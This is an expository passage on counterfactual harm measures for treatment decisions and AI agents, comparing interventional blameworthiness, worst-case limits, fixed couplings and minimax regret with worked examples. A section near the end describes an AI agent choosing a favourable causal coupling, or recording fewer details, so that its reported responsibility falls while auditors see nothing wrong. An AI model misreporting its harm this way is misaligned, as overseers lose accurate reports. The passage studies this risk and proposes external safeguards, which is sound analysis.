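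In Mueller and Pearl's longer invented example, a trial finds that a drug lowers the death rate from 79 to 51 percent, with the same results for men and women. A survey then records who chooses to take the drug and who survives. Combining the two sources shows that the drug kills 21 percent of men, who would have lived without it, and no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that men face a real decision that the trial alone did not reveal.

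Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that average effects reveal the danger too, if one also uses what each man was inclined to do. The trial and the survey together determine these death rates:

| Men's inclination | Share of men | Death rate with the drug | Death rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take the drug | 70% | 30% | 100% |
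| To avoid it | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men inclined to avoid it. They make up 30 percent of men, so 0.3 × 0.7 gives the 21 percent. If a doctor lets men follow their inclinations, 30 percent die, compared with 51 percent if all take the drug. The doctor can find the better policy without a counterfactual measure of harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. With trial data alone, the lower bound on the probability of counterfactual harm is above zero exactly when the treatment is worse on average. When a suitable survey is added, the bound is above zero exactly when the treatment is worse on average in at least one of the two groups defined by people's inclinations. They conclude that detecting harm never requires counterfactual logic.

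However, detecting harm is not enough for an owner who tolerates a small amount of it. That owner needs to know how much harm there is, which the theorem does not address. With trial data alone, neither approach even detects the harm from treatment 2, which kills 10 percent of patients who would have lived.

### When pairwise comparisons go in a circle

Even when the coupling is known, an agent that only counts how many people do worse can make strange choices. *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) gives an invented example with three options for latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

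| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Under every coupling, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A clinic that switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. Ranking options by expected utility cannot produce such a cycle, because each option has a single expected utility.

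This objection is weaker against the measure that Richens and colleagues use, which accounts for the size of each loss and gives each option a single number if the default stays fixed. The problem in the example can arise for any agent that measures responsibility against its current practice and then updates that practice.

### What any average can miss

Richens and colleagues give an example of what interventional blameworthiness can permit. Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

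Multiplying Alice's return by 20 raises its expected value to $2,000, so this action has zero interventional blameworthiness. But if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. If the return is normally distributed, the expected harm is about $158. The coupling is known here because the assistant multiplies the same market return that Alice would have received anyway.

Penalising risk does not solve the problem. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance never chooses the certain $10, however large the multiple, and may cancel the investment instead. It treats ordinary market swings as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises expected harm multiplies the investment if λ is below about 12 and takes the $10 if λ is higher.

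The theorem by Richens and colleagues on factual objectives shows that no other score averaged over outcomes would avoid such problems everywhere. For any such score, some change in the environment can lead to needless harm. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent has a default and at least two other actions. For any two of these actions, the best outcome under either is better for the user than the worst outcome under the other.
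- Nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome.
- The environment can change in any way that affects only how outcomes arise from actions, circumstances and noise.

The proof starts with two actions of equal utility and equal harm, then compares two environments with the same outcome probabilities. If one action is more harmful than the other, Richens and colleagues mix it with the default action, which does no harm, until the harms match. A tie in the scores counts as a failure, since the agent might choose the more harmful action.

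The proof requires only that the score be the same in both environments, so it also applies to interventional blameworthiness, which is not exactly an average score because it compares two probabilities. It applies to a penalty based on the upper bound as well. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a worst-case limit to interventional blameworthiness. The theorem does not apply to an agent that knows the causal model and penalises expected harm, for any λ above zero.

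How worrying the theorem is depends on one's position in the dispute about counterfactual facts. The theorem proves that bad environments exist, but not that they are common. In the environments it constructs, the options are equally good for users on average, so someone who cares only about observable results would see no loss. The remaining question is whether it matters which patients die when the number of deaths is the same.

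### Fixing the coupling in advance

A fixed coupling gives the agent a definite figure for harm and allows finer choices than a worst-case limit. Richens and colleagues show this with a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent. The model assumes that a patient's background variation in symptoms is the same at every dose, so it cancels when comparing a dose with no drug. The harm figures depend on this assumption, which the trials did not establish.

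Chaoge and colleagues adopt a similar assumption to avoid the over-caution of worst-case limits. Each person has a hidden trait U, which follows a standard normal distribution and is the same with or without treatment:

outcome = average for that treatment + spread for that treatment × U

Suppose higher outcomes are better, and treatment raises the average outcome by 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 3. If the same standard normal noise U affects a person's outcome with and without treatment, treatment changes that outcome by 2 + 2U, which makes 16 percent of people worse off. If the noise were independent under the two options, 26 percent would be worse off, but every trial result would be the same.

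The method was tested on two standard data sets, one about home visits to children and one about twins, with simulated outcomes so that the true harm was known.

| Data set | Limit on share harmed | True share harmed, no limit | True share harmed, with limit | Loss of welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | 3% | 13.8% | 5.0% | 6% |
| Twins | 2% | 9.2% | 4.6% | 7% |

The method prevented about half or more of the harm with a modest sacrifice, but both policies exceeded their limits. Chaoge and colleagues attribute the excess to estimation error, and the simulated outcomes in this test did follow the assumed coupling. In further tests with a 3 percent limit, where the hidden traits under the two options were only partly correlated, true harm was between 3.2 and 4.2 percent. Outside a simulation, no one would have noticed the excess, because such harm does not appear in the records.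 Chaoge and colleagues suggest that future work apply the limit to a cautious upper estimate of harm.

A prior over couplings also yields a single value, but a neutral prior may not help with the decision. If a doctor uses a uniform prior over the range from 0 to 0.2, both treatments have an expected harm of 0.1, and a limit of 0.05 still forbids both. To justify permitting one and forbidding the other, the doctor needs to know how the treatments work, for example that treatment 1 either cures a patient or has no effect.

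### Who should choose the coupling

An agent that can choose its own causal model can lower its reported responsibility without changing its behaviour. For delegation, it can report any figure from 0.1 to 0.3, so it can meet a limit of 0.15 by picking a favourable coupling. Every coupling that gives a figure in that range fits the trial perfectly, so an auditor who checks the agent's predictions will find nothing wrong.

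The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose its developers train it to minimise

prediction error + penalty × reported responsibility

and the training can adjust the coupling. The coupling has no effect on prediction error, so training can reduce the total by moving the coupling towards the most favourable one. The reported figure would drift down to 0.1, which is the interventional blameworthiness of delegating. A manipulated coupling therefore gives the same answers as interventional blameworthiness while appearing to measure something more demanding.

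Even with the coupling assumption fixed, an agent may be able to lower its estimate of its expected responsibility by recording fewer details about its jobs or by choosing a convenient default action.

The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the agent settle on the model before the agent knows which actions the model will permit, and to prevent training from changing it. Sarvet and Stensrud say that choosing among methods for handling an undetermined quantity gives the investigator an extra subjective degree of freedom. Publishing the whole range next to the chosen figure would at least show how much that choice can affect the result. Straitouri and colleagues urge caution about relying on their own untestable monotonicity assumption in high-stakes settings, and Chaoge and colleagues say that knowledge of the subject must justify theirs.

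The limit and the harm aversion λ express values. Mueller and Pearl stress that patients reasonably differ in how they weigh a chance of benefit against a risk of harm, so a patient can choose her own λ. Who should set the coupling depends on whether it describes a fact. If there is a fact about whether an allergy kills people who would otherwise have lived, people who understand the drug should judge it. If Dawid's doubts are right and there is no such fact, the coupling is a convention about how suspicious to be, and the people who would bear the harm have a stronger claim to set it.

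Whoever chooses a coupling must also specify the outcomes of all actions together. Suppose actions a, b and c each fail on half of the jobs. Every pair cannot fail on opposite jobs, because if a and b do, and b and c do, then a and c fail on exactly the same jobs. An agent that picks a separate coupling for each pair may be using figures that no single model could produce.

### Minimising the largest regret

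Another approach, minimax regret, picks the action with the lowest maximum regret over all couplings that fit the data. An action's regret is how much worse it scores than the best available action. Sarvet and Stensrud report that Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang proposed this approach for treatment decisions in which killing a patient who would have lived counts for more than saving one who would have died.

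For treatment 1 alone with λ = 2, the score for treating is between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the coupling, and the score for not treating is 0.5. The largest possible regret is 0.1 for treating and 0.3 for not treating, so the minimax regret rule recommends treating. If the penalty used the upper bound on expected responsibility instead, treating would score 0.4 and the agent would not treat.

For one action and a default, minimax regret amounts to using the midpoint of the range as the harm figure:

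| Rule | Harm figure used | Treats if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable coupling | 0 | No limit |
| Minimax regret | 0.1 | 3 |
| Uniform prior over the range | 0.1 | 3 |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Oddly, the rule stops recommending treatment when the doctor can also choose treatment 2, which has the same death rate as treatment 1. If the doctor chooses treatment 1, it might do the maximum harm while treatment 2 does none. Treatment 1 would then score 0.4 and treatment 2 would score 0.8, a regret of 0.4. Choosing treatment 2 has the same maximum regret, for the same reason. Not treating still has a maximum regret of 0.3, so the rule recommends leaving patients untreated. If the doctor may choose between the treatments by coin flip, the maximum regret of treating drops to 0.2 and the rule recommends treatment again.

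Sarvet and Stensrud note that minimising regret departs from classical decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility. They add that minimax regret, worst-case rules and priors can still lead to different actions however much data the agent has.

Existing work on treatment choice mostly tries to reduce these disagreements. Chaoge and colleagues take their definition of harm from Nathan Kallus, whose 2022 paper derived sharp bounds on the fraction of people a treatment leaves worse off. Sawant and Stensrud expect such bounds to tighten as recorded characteristics predict outcomes better, at least when only two outcomes are possible.

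### When the rules agree

For a fixed limit, the rules disagree only if the limit falls inside the range. Interventional blameworthiness is the bottom of the range, a worst-case limit uses the top, and any coupling that fits the failure rates gives a figure in between. All the rules therefore forbid delegation if the limit is below 0.1 and permit it if the limit is 0.3 or more. Disagreement is rare when either action almost always succeeds or almost always fails, because the range is then narrow.

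If the agent weighs harm against other gains instead of using a limit, it can check both ends of the range. An action is better than the default under every coupling if its gain in expected utility is more than λ times the upper bound, and worse under every coupling if the gain is less than λ times the lower bound. When λ is zero, harm and benefit count equally, and the decision doesn't depend on the coupling. Sarvet and Stensrud give a slightly more general form of this condition, which others have called gain equality.

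The rules also agree when an agent has only two actions, compares each with the other, and wants the one with less responsibility. Delegating carries 0.1 more expected responsibility than keeping the job under any coupling. It also has the higher upper bound (0.3 versus 0.2) and the higher interventional blameworthiness (0.1 versus 0). An agent choosing only between delegating a job and doing it itself can therefore keep the job without determining the coupling.
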